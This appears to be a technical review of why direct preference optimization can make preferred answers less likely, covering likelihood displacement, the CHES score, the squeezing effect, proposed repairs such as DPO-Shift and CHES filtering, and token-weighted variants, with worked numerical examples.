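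This suggests that a closing bracket in a structured record will usually lose little probability. Such tokens can still take up training signal because there are so many of them. *TAB-PO* sorts the tokens of structured records into those that decide whether the record is correct, punctuation, and other formatting such as field names. In training with DPO and several of its variants, a visible share of the gradient came from punctuation and formatting, which the paper calls gradient dilution. But the size of a token's gradient doesn't show whether its probability rises or falls, so gradient dilution is not in itself evidence of erosion.

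### When the suffix helps instead

The direction of the suffix effect can reverse. Swap the two probabilities, so that the suffix token has 0.6 after "17" and 0.9 after "18". The preferred answer's push is now the larger one, and the shared logits move by (0.3, −0.3). The suffix token gains

0.4 × 0.3 + (−0.4) × (−0.3) = 0.24

in the preferred answer and 0.06 in the rejected one. A longer suffix now makes the preferred answer more likely. If the token has the same probabilities in both contexts, including those of all the alternatives, the pushes cancel and nothing changes.

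The more common direction may depend on how developers make the pairs. When they create the rejected answer by changing one fact in a good answer, the suffix was written to follow the original fact and will often fit less well after the altered one, as the theorem requires. When they instead correct one mistake in a model's own answer, the suffix was written to follow the mistake. The model may then give the suffix a higher probability in the rejected answer, and the suffix effect could help the preferred one. This is an inference from the formula, and Yuan and colleagues' experiments do not test it.

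Even a suffix token that is more likely after "17" can gain probability if the alternatives differ. Suppose its probability is 0.9 after "17", with the remaining 0.1 on one other word, and 0.85 after "18", with the remaining 0.15 on a third word. The correct token's logit falls by 0.05, but the logit of the only alternative after "17" falls by 0.1. The net change in the preferred answer is −0.005 + 0.01 = +0.005. The theorem excludes this case by requiring every alternative to be at most as likely after the preferred token, which is a strict condition for a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens.

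The assumption of shared logits matters just as much. If the contexts after "17" and "18" had separate logits, the update from the rejected answer could not affect the preferred answer. A suffix token with probability 0.9 would then gain 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

Real models lie somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that only the output matrix learns, that the hidden states in the two contexts have length 1 and cosine similarity κ, and that effects between different positions are negligible. The change in the suffix token, again with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, is then

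0.02 − 0.08κ

At κ = 1 this gives the theorem's −0.06. The change is zero at κ = 0.25, and below that the suffix helps the preferred answer. At κ = 0.5 each suffix token subtracts 0.02, so 40 of them cancel the gain of 0.8. With any two-token vocabulary, the suffix token loses probability when κ is greater than (1 − a)/(1 − b), where a is its probability after the preferred token and b its probability after the rejected one. If a is smaller than b, this threshold is above 1, so the token cannot lose probability at any similarity.

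The hidden states after "The sum is 17" and "The sum is 18" are probably very similar, since the texts differ by one number. Shared logits are therefore most plausible for near-identical answers. *Unintentional Unalignment* also traces falling probabilities to similar hidden states, and measures that similarity with the CHES score.

### The sentiment experiment

Yuan and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. They fine-tuned it with supervised training, then ran DPO on a sentiment task. Each prompt was a short statement, such as "Happy mothers day mom xoxo." The preferred answer named the correct sentiment, and the rejected answer named the wrong one.

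The conference version of the paper lists three answer formats, and the April 2025 revision compares four. In the conference version, the preferred answers are "positive", "It has a positive sentiment." and "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement." Each rejected answer replaces "positive" with "negative".

In the single-word case, theory predicts that the preferred answer will become more likely and the rejected one less likely. Yuan and colleagues prove this for a model in which only the output layer is trained and all M words start with equal probability. The gradients of the two words' log-probabilities then have positive squared norms, but their inner product is −‖h‖²/M, where h is the hidden state. Because the inner product is negative, lowering the probability of "negative" raises that of "positive".

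The log-probability curves followed the predicted order. The preferred answer became more likely in the single-word format and less likely in both formats with a suffix, with a larger drop for the longer suffix. The cosine similarity between g+ and g− also matched the prediction. It quickly turned negative and stayed negative for single words, but it was positive for the longer answers and increased with suffix length.

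The order of the curves is weaker evidence than it looks, because an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Anything that makes each token a little less likely will lower the log-probability of a longer answer more, whether or not the theorem describes the cause.

Yuan and colleagues examined the mechanism more directly by computing, for one pair in the longest format, the similarity between the gradients of every token in the preferred answer and every token in the rejected one. The similarity was negative between "positive" and "negative", but much higher between identical tokens, and close to 1 for some of them. It must be exactly 1 for the words "It", "has" and "a", because they belong to the shared prefix. Only the tokens in "sentiment based on my judgement.", which come after the answers diverge, can show whether identical tokens have similar gradients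 in different contexts. High similarity there would support the assumption of shared logits, but a token in the preferred answer loses probability only if the gradient of the same token in the rejected answer is also larger.

The preferred answer fell even though the inner product was too small to meet the overall condition for a fall. In the revised paper, Yuan and colleagues concede that "our conditions are not violated for the short and long suffix cases". The conference version does not mention this mismatch. Its plot of cosine similarities runs only up to about 0.4, far below the values on TL;DR. At 0.4, the formula predicts a fall only if the rejected answer's gradient is at least two and a half times as long as the preferred one's.

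The theorem about single tokens may not explain the fall either. If the supervised training used the same answer templates, GPT-2 probably already gave "sentiment based on my judgement." a probability near 1 after either word. Each suffix token would then have started with almost no gradient, and the predicted loss per token would have been tiny. So the experiment supports a link between longer suffixes and larger falls, but doesn't establish its cause.

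One likely reason for the mismatch is that the condition describes a single pair and one plain gradient step. Actual training averages the gradients of many pairs, and optimizers such as AdamW rescale the step for each parameter. Wu and colleagues point out that both change the update. With AdamW, the plain inner product of g+ and g− no longer determines whether the preferred answer becomes more or less likely.

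Averaging over pairs matters especially in this task, because the preferred answer to a happy message is the rejected answer to a sad one. A pair with a sad prompt pushes down "sentiment based on my judgement." after "positive", and a pair with a happy prompt pushes the same text up. The prompts differ, but the words just before the suffix are identical, so the two pairs probably affect each other strongly. A condition that compares only the two answers to the same prompt omits this interaction.

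## Why can the preferred answer become less likely, and can a sequence-level change prevent it?

DPO trains a model only to widen the margin between the preferred and rejected answers, so the preferred answer's log-probability can fall as long as the rejected answer's falls more. *Unintentional Unalignment* named this likelihood displacement and defined it as occurring when the loss has improved but the average log-probability of the preferred answers is lower than before training. The same comparison can be made for a single pair. Even after displacement, the preferred answer often remains more likely than the rejected one.

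Probabilities add up to one, so other answers must gain what the preferred answer loses. Displacement is benign if those answers are about as good, such as "The sum comes to 17", and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as "The sum is 16 in total". Almost any displacement is catastrophic in mathematics, because few answers to a problem are correct.

The effect also appears on pairs held out from training. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared a supervised Llama 3 8B model with the same model after DPO, and found that the average log-probabilities of both answers in these pairs were lower after DPO.

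### Answers of a single token

Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, many training examples, long answers, or the supervised training before DPO. The experiment in *Unintentional Unalignment* removes most of these factors. Each prompt asked whether a statement was something the model would say, and the answer was one token. The researchers fine-tuned three models from 2024 on 1,000 such prompts, then ran 100 DPO steps on a single prompt with one preferred and one rejected token. They did ten runs for each token pair, with randomly chosen prompts, and excluded any run in which the loss rose at any step.

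| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall in the preferred token's probability | Notable gains by tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none |
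| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. When the preferred and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to other spellings of the preferred token, such as "yes" instead of "Yes". When they had similar meanings, some of it went to the opposite answer, so training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" could make it more likely to say "Yes".

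Each fall in the table is the largest between any two steps of a run, not the change from start to end. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained 0.40 in probability on average after five steps, and it was among the top three gainers in all eight runs that the researchers kept. By step 25 it had dropped out of the top three, and by step 100 most of the probability had moved to "no" and "No" with a space in front. In Gemma-2B, the probability of "No" was 0.84 higher at step 100 than at the start. Those Gemma runs therefore don't show displacement under the paper's before-and-after definition, but they show that the preferred token can lose probability for a while as the loss improves.

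The preferred token's probability also fell, by 0.10 to 0.99, in models that had skipped the supervised stage, so that stage is not necessary for the drop.

### The direction between two embeddings

The output matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, called the token's output embedding and written W. A token's logit is the inner product of this vector and the hidden state h. For a pair of single tokens, the normalizing term of the softmax cancels, and the difference between the log-probabilities is

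log π(y+) − log π(y−) = ⟨W(y+) − W(y−), h⟩

DPO therefore moves the hidden state in the direction W(y+) − W(y−). This changes the logit of every token z, including tokens that appear in neither answer, in proportion to ⟨W(z), W(y+) − W(y−)⟩.

If "No" and "Never" have similar embeddings, the subtraction removes much of what they share, including their negative meaning. The remaining direction may have little to do with "No". As an invented example, let the first coordinate of each embedding stand for denial and the second for plainness. The direction from "Never" to "No" is then (3, 3) − (6, 0) = (−3, 3), which means less denial and more plainness. With a vocabulary of three tokens and a step of size 1/18, the probabilities change as follows:

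| Token | Output embedding | Inner product with (−3, 3) | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (3, 3) | 0 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Never | (6, 0) | −18 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Yes | (−3, 3) | +18 | 0.20 | 0.42 |

As intended, DPO has made "No" 19 times as likely as "Never", up from 7 times, but the probability of "Yes" has also more than doubled.

To check real embeddings, the researchers split W(y+) − W(y−) into a part parallel to W(y+) and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer for all six pairs in the experiment. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the perpendicular part had length 3.14 and the parallel part 0.16, so a step along W(y+) − W(y−) hardly moves the hidden state along the embedding of "No".

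The same reasoning applies to the differing token in a longer answer, because a shared prefix acts as part of the prompt. The embeddings of "17" and "18" are probably similar, so training on a pair that differs only in these tokens could make a third number more likely.

### Why single-word pairs looked safe

This seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues, who proved that DPO handles single-word pairs as intended. The difference lies in which parameters learn. If the hidden state and the output embeddings both learn, the proof in *Unintentional Unalignment* gives

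change in log π(y+) ∝ ⟨W(y+) − W̄, W(y+) − W(y−)⟩ + (1 − p₊ + p₋)‖h‖²

Here W̄ is the average output embedding, weighted by the model's probabilities, and p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of the two tokens. The first term comes from moving the hidden state and can be negative, while the second comes from changing the output embeddings and is never negative. In the invented example, the first is −1.8 and the second is about +0.3, so "No" becomes less likely.

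Yuan and colleagues freeze the hidden state, which removes the first term and leaves only the second, so the preferred token's probability cannot fall. They also assume that all words start with equal probability, but the result holds without this assumption because 1 − p₊ + p₋ is never negative. The result does depend on the frozen hidden state, and ordinary training does not keep the hidden state frozen.

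### The CHES score

Longer answers bring in the hidden states at every position. The formula for the preferred answer then includes an inner product for each pair of positions, with a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions. Across three models and two datasets, more than 69 percent of these coefficients were positive on average. Setting them all to one gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

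CHES(y+, y−) = ⟨H₊, H₋⟩ − ‖H₊‖²

H₊ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the preferred answer's tokens, and H₋ is the same sum for the rejected answer. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's likelihood. The score resembles the inner-product condition for gradients in form, but uses hidden states instead.

The researchers tested the CHES score on two general preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They ranked the pairs by score and took five subsets of 512 pairs each, at the lowest scores, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the highest scores. Then they trained a separate model on each subset. Ranking the subsets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how much log-probability their preferred answers lost. In the lowest-scoring subsets, the preferred answers gained log-probability.

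In the same test, normalized edit distance, which measures how many token changes turn one answer into the other, did not predict displacement. The preferred answers became more likely in almost every subset. The inner product of the two final hidden states did not predict displacement either. Pal and colleagues had shown in controlled settings that pairs with a small edit distance can cause displacement, but in ordinary preference data, similar representations predict it better than edit distance does. A model can represent two answers similarly even when they share few words, as often happens with differently worded refusals.

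Part of the score's success may come from length. If every hidden state were the same vector of length 1, the score would be |y+| × (|y−| − |y+|). That is 21 when the preferred answer has 7 tokens and the rejected one has 10, and −30 when the lengths are swapped. Real hidden states are similar enough for this to matter, since over 99 percent of their inner products in Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback were positive. The rejected answer was often longer in high-scoring pairs and shorter in low-scoring pairs. A longer rejected answer also has a larger gradient, which can cause displacement by itself. The experiment did not test the plain difference in length as a predictor, so it can't show how much of the score's success comes from length.

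The raw score can mislead when the two answers are nearly identical. Two identical answers score exactly zero, and DPO learns nothing from them. A pair that differs by one substituted token, with almost unchanged hidden states, also scores near zero, which is lower than many pairs with a long rejected answer. For filtering, the researchers use a second version of the score that replaces the sums with averages over tokens. A near-identical pair probably ranks close to the top under that version.

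Other pairs in the dataset can make the preferred answer even less likely. For single-token answers, the paper proves that a second pair usually lowers the probability of the first pair's preferred token if that token is the second pair's rejected answer. A second pair with neither a matching preferred token nor a matching rejected token can have the same effect. It is enough that the model, given the first prompt, already assigns a higher probability to the second pair's preferred token than to its rejected one.

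### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) explain displacement through the downward push on rejected answers. This push moves probability mainly to whatever was already most likely under the model, which they call the squeezing effect. They use it to explain why running DPO for too long makes even desired answers less likely.

For example, suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one. With a step of size 1, its logit falls by 0.99, while the other logits rise by 0.80 and 0.19, in proportion to their probabilities. The new probabilities are about 0.88, 0.11 and 0.002. The most likely token gained about 0.08. At most 0.01 of that could come from the rejected token, so nearly all of it came from the second token, which training had not targeted.

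If the token at 0.19 is the preferred one, DPO also pushes it up. With that push included, its logit rises by 1 in total, the rejected token's falls by 1 and the most likely token's stays the same, so the preferred token's probability rises to 0.39. *Unintentional Unalignment* argues more generally that, with a fixed hidden state, the upward push always offsets the squeezing, so squeezing alone cannot explain why a preferred token's probability falls.

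The upward and downward pushes act on the same next-token distribution only where both answers have the same context. After "The sum is", the upward push acts on "17" and the downward push acts on "18". After "The sum is 18", only the downward push on "in total." acts, so squeezing can take full effect. This effect reaches the preferred answer through the parameters that the two answers' contexts share.

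*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes squeezing to easy negatives, rejected answers that the model already ranks far below the preferred one. The factor c shrinks for such pairs, but often not enough to control the rejected answer's gradient. Near-identical answers usually start with similar probabilities, so the rejected one is not an easy negative at first, but it can become one once training has pushed its probability down.

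The preferred answer can become more likely early in training and less likely later. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one update on a single pair made the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Slightly edited versions of the preferred answer, with synonyms or different punctuation, also became more likely. In a near-identical pair, the rejected answer is itself such a version. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) plots a longer run, in which the preferred answer's log-probability rises slowly and then declines, while the rejected answer's falls throughout.

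*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao et al., 2025) reproduced the rise and fall in a small network with four prompts and ten possible answers. Preferred and rejected answers each started at a probability of 0.12, as they might if the model had written them itself. The preferred answers gained probability at first, then lost it to two answers that appeared in no training pair. The size of the effect depended on the starting probabilities, and it was relatively mild in this case.

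Their explanation is less convincing. They differentiate the loss with respect to each answer's probability and find that, as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, the derivative for that answer grows without limit while the derivative for the preferred answer vanishes. But training changes parameters, so the chain rule multiplies each derivative by the matching probability to give the coefficient on that answer's log-probability gradient. The two coefficients are always equal in size, at ±βc. The gradients with respect to the logits are still imbalanced, but the imbalance is bounded.

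### What the repairs do to shared tokens

Most proposed fixes either give each answer a different weight or change which pairs the model trains on. They act on whole sequences, so none of them gives "17" a larger coefficient than "in" or "total". They do affect the shared prefix, which plain DPO does not directly affect.

One fix is the likelihood term described earlier. DPOP, from Pal and colleagues, gives the preferred answer extra weight only while its probability is below its starting value. DPO-Shift, from Yang and colleagues, multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio by a number f between zero and one. Other methods divide by length or scale the gradients of the two answers to the same size.

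| Change to DPO | Net coefficient on a shared prefix token |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Likelihood term with strength λ | λ |
| DPOP with extra weight λ | λβc while y+ is below its starting probability, otherwise 0 |
| DPO-Shift | (1 − f)βc |
| Division by length | (1/\|y+\| − 1/\|y−\|)βc |
| Gradients scaled to equal size | proportional to 1/‖g+‖ − 1/‖g−‖ |

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead changes the measure of distance from the reference model, which replaces the log-ratio in the loss with another function of the probability ratio. The two answers then generally get different coefficients, so the shared prefix no longer cancels.

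### Raising the preferred answer

A likelihood term adds λ‖g+‖² to the change in the preferred answer's log-probability. The answer now falls only if

⟨g+, g−⟩ > (1 + λ/(βc)) ‖g+‖²

When β and λ are both 0.1 and c is one half, the preferred answer becomes less likely only if the inner product exceeds 3‖g+‖², compared with ‖g+‖² under plain DPO. As the margin grows, c shrinks and this threshold rises.

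*Unintentional Unalignment* reports large drops in two models trained to refuse unsafe prompts. Plain DPO lowered the average log-probability of the preferred answers by 59.2 in Gemma-2B-IT and 48.1 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With an added likelihood term, it rose by 20.2 and 28.6 instead. But this term trains the model to imitate the whole preferred answer, including filler and mistakes that had nothing to do with why it was preferred, so a higher probability for the answer doesn't prove that the model has learned the difference that decided the preference.

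DPOP starts this imitation only once the answer as a whole has lost probability, so it can miss losses on single tokens. In the earlier calculation, the differing token gained 0.80 and each suffix token lost 0.06. With 13 suffix tokens, the answer still gains 0.02 overall, so DPOP's extra weight stays off even though all 13 lose probability.

### Weakening the rejected answer

DPO-Shift has a simple one-step theory. If the factor c stays about the same, then compared with plain DPO, and leaving out positive common factors, it changes the preferred answer and the margin by

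change in log π(y+): (1 − f)⟨g+, g−⟩

change in the margin: (1 − f)(⟨g+, g−⟩ − ‖g−‖²)

DPO-Shift helps the preferred answer exactly when the two answers' gradients have a positive inner product. Yang and colleagues found that, for Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback's test set, this inner product was positive for 71.4 percent of pairs, and DPO-Shift's effect on the margin was negative for 81.7 percent. DPO-Shift therefore usually makes the preferred answer more likely but reduces the margin, and for more than a quarter of pairs it doesn't help the preferred answer. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping f close to 1, and report that DPO-Shift can outperform DPO on MT-Bench.

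Because a long shared prefix makes this inner product larger, some of the gain in log π(y+) may come from the shared opening rather than from a better choice at the token where the answers differ. In an extreme case among the paper's examples of similar answers, the preferred and rejected answers are both printed as "Female." If they are identical, plain DPO gets no update from the pair, while DPO-Shift trains the model to imitate the answer.

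Scaling both gradients to the same size goes further. Both answers then move as intended if the cosine similarity between the gradients is below 1, which is true unless they point in exactly the same direction. This guarantee covers only one small, plain gradient step on one pair, and the method requires a separate gradient for each answer. Scaling also means that the shared prefix's contributions to the two gradients no longer cancel, so the prefix gets a net upward push if the rejected answer has the larger gradient. Yan and colleagues propose a looser version with adaptive weights on the two gradients, and describe a trade-off between preventing displacement and staying close to preference learning.

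### Length and target margins

Dividing by length has little effect when the two answers are nearly identical. Fan and colleagues saw the scores of both answers decline during training with AlphaDPO, a SimPO variant with an adaptive target margin.

Their own method, ξ-DPO, trains the ratio (a₊ − a₋)/|a₊ + a₋| towards a target ξ, where a₊ and a₋ are the preferred and rejected answers' average log-probabilities per token. In their plots, the preferred answer's score rises and the rejected answer's falls, but part of the rise may come from shared text. The ratio's gradient weights the preferred answer in proportion to |a₋| and the rejected answer in proportion to |a₊|. With averages of −0.5 and −0.6 and equal lengths, the weights are in the ratio 6 to 5, so a sixth of the preferred answer's upward push remains on the shared prefix. If the model gives the rejected answer the higher average instead,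 the prefix is pushed down.

SimPO keeps pushing the two answers' scores apart strongly until the difference approaches the target margin γ. For two answers of n tokens each, a score difference of γ corresponds to a difference of nγ/β in total log-probability. With 100 tokens, β = 2 and γ = 6, this is 300, which would make the preferred answer e³⁰⁰ times as likely as the rejected one. A single differing token can hardly produce a difference that large, so the loss keeps lowering the probability of identical tokens after it. With γ = 1, the required difference falls to 50, which is still large.

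Fan and colleagues tested smaller targets with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. On pairs with a small reward gap, lowering γ from 6 to 3 raised the win rate from 3.2 to 46.9 percent, and lowering γ to 1 raised the win rate to 49.5 percent. On pairs with a large gap, which they trained with a higher β, the win rate fell from 31.5 to 30.2 percent. The result supports smaller targets for pairs that are close in quality, but such pairs need not share many tokens, so a test on near-identical wording would be more direct. A smaller target also makes training ease off sooner without changing the relative weights of the tokens.

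### Removing similar pairs

Filtering by CHES removes the pairs most likely to cause displacement and leaves the loss function unchanged. In the refusal experiment, keeping the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-normalized scores prevented refusals from declining, though the log-probability of the preferred answers in the filtered set still fell by 45.7 and 27.7. Filtering thus made displacement less harmful but did not stop it. Keeping up to 15 percent of the pairs gave similar results, but refusals declined again when more were kept.

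Discarding most of the data loses information, and near-identical pairs are among the most likely to be discarded. Yet a pair that differs in one number shows precisely what was wrong with the rejected answer. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that similar pairs may still hold useful local information even when a margin-based loss can't use it safely. It judges a change to the parameters by each probability separately, so a good change makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely.

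## Does DPO already find the tokens that matter, and can reward estimates do better?

In theory, DPO can learn which tokens caused one answer to be preferred, even though each pair has only one preference label. The evidence that it does so in practice is limited to a few examples with conflicting results. Newer methods estimate how much each token matters and weight the loss accordingly. Most of them beat DPO on chat benchmarks, but their main experiments do not separately test pairs that differ in only a few tokens.

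### Tokens as actions

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues treat writing an answer as a series of decisions. The state s is the prompt plus the answer so far, and the action a is the next token. Appending a to s gives the next state, s′. Each token has a reward r(s, a), and an answer's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards.

The value V(s) is the reward that the best possible model can expect from state s onwards, minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model. It is zero once the answer has ended. For this best model, every token satisfies

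β log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

The left side is the token's implicit reward, or token score for short. The right side is the token's own reward plus the change it makes to future reward. This sum is an advantage because it measures how much better the token is than the expected outcome in that state.

Adding up the scores of a whole answer cancels every value except the first, because V(s′) at one token is V(s) at the next:

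β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] = Σ r(s, a) − V(prompt)

Both answers have the same prompt, so V(prompt) cancels in their difference. This leaves the ordinary DPO loss and its gradient unchanged, but each token's log-ratio can now be interpreted individually.

In the example about 12 and 5, suppose an answer with the right number receives a reward of 1 at its final full stop, and an answer with a wrong number receives 0. Let β be 1, and let the reference model produce "17" half of the time and wrong numbers otherwise. The value before the number is log(0.5e + 0.5), or about 0.62. It rises to 1 after "17" and falls to 0 after "18", so "17" scores +0.38 and "18" scores −0.62. The value doesn't change at "in" or "total", so both score zero. The full stop in the correct answer also scores zero, because the reward of 1 is offset by the value's drop from 1 to 0.

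The best model therefore assigns the credit to the differing token, even though the reward comes three tokens later. The shared opening also scores zero if it doesn't affect the chance of a correct number.

### Why one verdict fits many token rewards

The verdict does not settle when the reward arrives. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and change the rewards to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

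This is called reward shaping in reinforcement learning. The added terms cancel along an answer just as the values did, which leaves Φ(end) − Φ(prompt). If Φ is zero at the end of every answer, both answers' totals change by the same amount, so the preference between them doesn't change. For example, setting Φ to 1 in every state between "17" and the end of the answer, and to 0 elsewhere, moves the reward from the full stop to "17".

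This ambiguity is harmless because, as a 1999 proof shows, shaping leaves the best model unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues add that DPO can represent one member of every family of rewards related by shaping. The best model gives "17" a score of +0.38 whether the reward arrives at "17" or at the full stop.

A more serious ambiguity comes from limited data. The proof applies to a model that is optimal for the rewards of all possible answers, but a single pair compares only two. As shown earlier, DPO can widen the margin at "17" and "18", but it can also do so by making "in total." less likely after "18". This would imply that "The sum is 18." should get a higher reward than "The sum is 18 in total.", and the pair doesn't rule that out.

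Other pairs can, because if "in total." ends about as many preferred answers as rejected ones, the pushes on it roughly balance, whereas wrong numbers occur mostly in rejected answers. Good credit assignment under DPO therefore depends on varied data. Rafailov and colleagues likewise write that the training data determine how close the learned advantage comes to the true reward.

### What the illustrations show

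To see whether a real model assigns credit well, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on the TL;DR summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and changed the salary offer from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management position. They coloured each token by its score. The false words stood out, and the other words scored about the same in both versions. The second error stood out even though it came after the first.

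*Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives a less favourable example. The task is to arrange five numbers in descending order and state the first. DPO's token scores were nearly uniform. They were lower for a few wrong tokens, such as "13", but did not reflect subtler differences between the answers.

*T-REG* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds three short examples, and in two of them DPO gave a positive score to a wrong answer. Both papers that report results less favourable to DPO introduce a rival method, so the researchers had reason to choose cases where DPO does badly. All the results could also be correct, since a salary of 250k is a glaring error and the models and training data differ.

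Illustrations can't show how often DPO finds the right token. In December 2024, Zhou and colleagues knew of no benchmark for token-level rewards and listed the lack of quantitative results as a limitation of their work. Later papers have mostly tested token scores indirectly, by using them in training and measuring the final model.

*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) also compared the 20 percent of tokens with the largest scores, positive or negative, early and late in DPO training. The two sets overlapped by 56 percent, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance. Earlier work had found large scores on punctuation and line breaks, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that this reflects an early stage of training. Their evidence is that the ranking of tokens gradually approaches the final ranking. But this would happen in any run where the ranking changes smoothly, and a stable ranking can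 still be wrong.

A token with a slightly negative score is not necessarily a mistake. Rafailov and colleagues show that on text sampled from the reference model, the average log-ratio equals minus the KL divergence between the two models, so the average is negative whenever the trained model differs from the reference model.

### Why normalizing terms do not cancel

Methods that weight tokens often start from a simpler problem, in which the model chooses each token for its own reward alone. The solution has the same form as the one for whole answers:

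r(s, a) = βₛ log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] + βₛ log Z(s)

Here βₛ is the strength of the penalty in state s, and Z(s) is the normalizing term that makes the probabilities add up to one. The original derivation of DPO had only one such term, which depended on the prompt and canceled out. Now each position has its own term, which depends on the text so far. That text is the same at the first four positions of the two sums, so the terms there cancel if the penalties are equal. At "in", one answer contributes Z("The sum is 17") and the other Z("The sum is 18"), and these generally differ.

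The leftover terms come from ignoring later rewards. If the model includes those rewards, each βₛ log Z(s) becomes the value V(s), which cancels with a term from the previous step. The terms still cancel when the penalty varies from state to state, as long as it depends only on the text before the token. Most of the weights discussed here don't meet this condition because they depend on the token itself, on the rest of the answer or on the other answer.

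TDPO, by Zeng and colleagues, removes the Z(s) terms by subtracting from each token's reward the average reward over the tokens that the reference model might have produced instead. Z(s) is the same for all of these tokens, so it cancels. The average log-ratio is minus the KL divergence, so subtracting it adds the divergence D(y) that appears in the TDPO loss.

*TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) takes the same approach but multiplies the divergence at each position by the token's weight. The extra terms made little difference in the paper's tests, where removing them lowered the share of safe answers from 96.7 to 95.3 percent.

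*TGDPO* drops the normalizing terms, arguing that they do not depend on the model being trained, so removing them does not change which updates improve a pair. This is correct for a single pair, but across a dataset the terms would change the factor c, which sets how much each pair counts. If a pair's weighted margin is 0 and its normalizing terms would add 2, c is 0.50 without them and 0.12 with them.

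Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, define a single weighted likelihood for the whole answer, which restores a single normalizing term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels. Their derivation is approximate because the weighted likelihoods need not add up to one over all answers, and it yields only a near-optimal model. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their normalizing terms do not cancel, and treat their loss as an approximation.

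### Weights from contrasting models or prompts

TIS-DPO estimates a token's reward by comparing two models, one that leans towards good answers and one that leans towards bad ones:

x = log [π_good(a | s) / π_bad(a | s)]

Liu and colleagues tried three ways to obtain the two models. In the first, they gave one model opposite instructions, such as to be harmless or harmful. In the second, they fine-tuned one copy on preferred answers and another on rejected ones. In the third, which worked best, they ran DPO twice, swapping the labels the second time.

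They clip x to the range from −0.5 to 1.5 and use eˣ as the token weight in the preferred answer and e⁻ˣ in the rejected one. A token that looks good can therefore have a weight as high as 4.48 in a preferred answer and as low as 0.22 in a rejected one. If "17" in the preferred answer has x = 1, its weight is 2.72. If "18" in the rejected answer has x = −1, clipping raises x to −0.5, so its weight is 1.65.

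T-REG needs only one model and two prompts. Each prompt contains the question and the finished answer, and asks for a rewrite that is either better or worse. The method does not generate the rewrites. It measures how likely each token of the original answer is under the two prompts, p_better and p_worse, and computes

r̂ = p_better / (p_better + p_worse) − 0.5

If "18" has a probability of 0.1 when the prompt asks for a better answer and 0.6 when it asks for a worse one, its reward is about −0.36. Zhou and colleagues keep the DPO loss and add a term that raises the probability of tokens with positive r̂ and lowers that of tokens with negative r̂, in both answers. They scale this term by α and by the same factor c as DPO. The normalizing terms cause no difficulty because the DPO loss is unchanged.

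The combined gradient is

∇L = −βc · [Σ (1 + αr̂) ∇ log π(y+ₜ) − Σ (1 − αr̂) ∇ log π(y−ₜ)]

where each term is conditional on the text before it. T-REG thus works like a weighted DPO with weights close to one. Since r̂ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the largest α that the researchers tried was 0.5, no weight leaves the range from 0.75 to 1.25.

### Weights from DPO's own scores

*TGDPO* uses the same two weights, 1 + αr̂ and 1 − αr̂, but puts them inside the margin, so they also affect c. It takes r̂ from the token scores of a DPO model, which must be trained first. It treats tokens with positive scores as good and those with negative scores as bad, although zero is not a natural boundary, for the reason given above.

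The printed formula keeps token weights close to 1. With α at 0.5, a token that has become ten times as likely gets a weight of 1.012 if the scores come from a DPO model with β = 0.01, and 1.115 if they come from a model with β = 0.1. Scores from the two models led to almost the same results, which *TGDPO* presents as robustness. It may also mean that the exact weights matter little, unless the implementation rescales the scores.

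Se-DPO, by Zhao and colleagues, instead updates the token weights during training. It starts with plain DPO for the first 4 percent of steps, because all token scores are zero at the beginning. A small neural network then computes a credit for each token from the size of its current score and the entropy of the reference model at that position. Entropy is high when the reference model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Se-DPO divides each credit by the answer's average credit, so the weights have a mean of one.

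The motivation is statistical. If each score is the true token reward r plus independent noise with variance σ², the weighted sum with the least noise gives each token a weight proportional to |r|/σ². Zhao and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.86 between the entropy and the variance of a token's score over the second half of training.

The formula uses the size of the score and ignores its sign. If DPO has correctly marked a token in the preferred answer as bad, Se-DPO can give that token a large weight and push its probability up harder.

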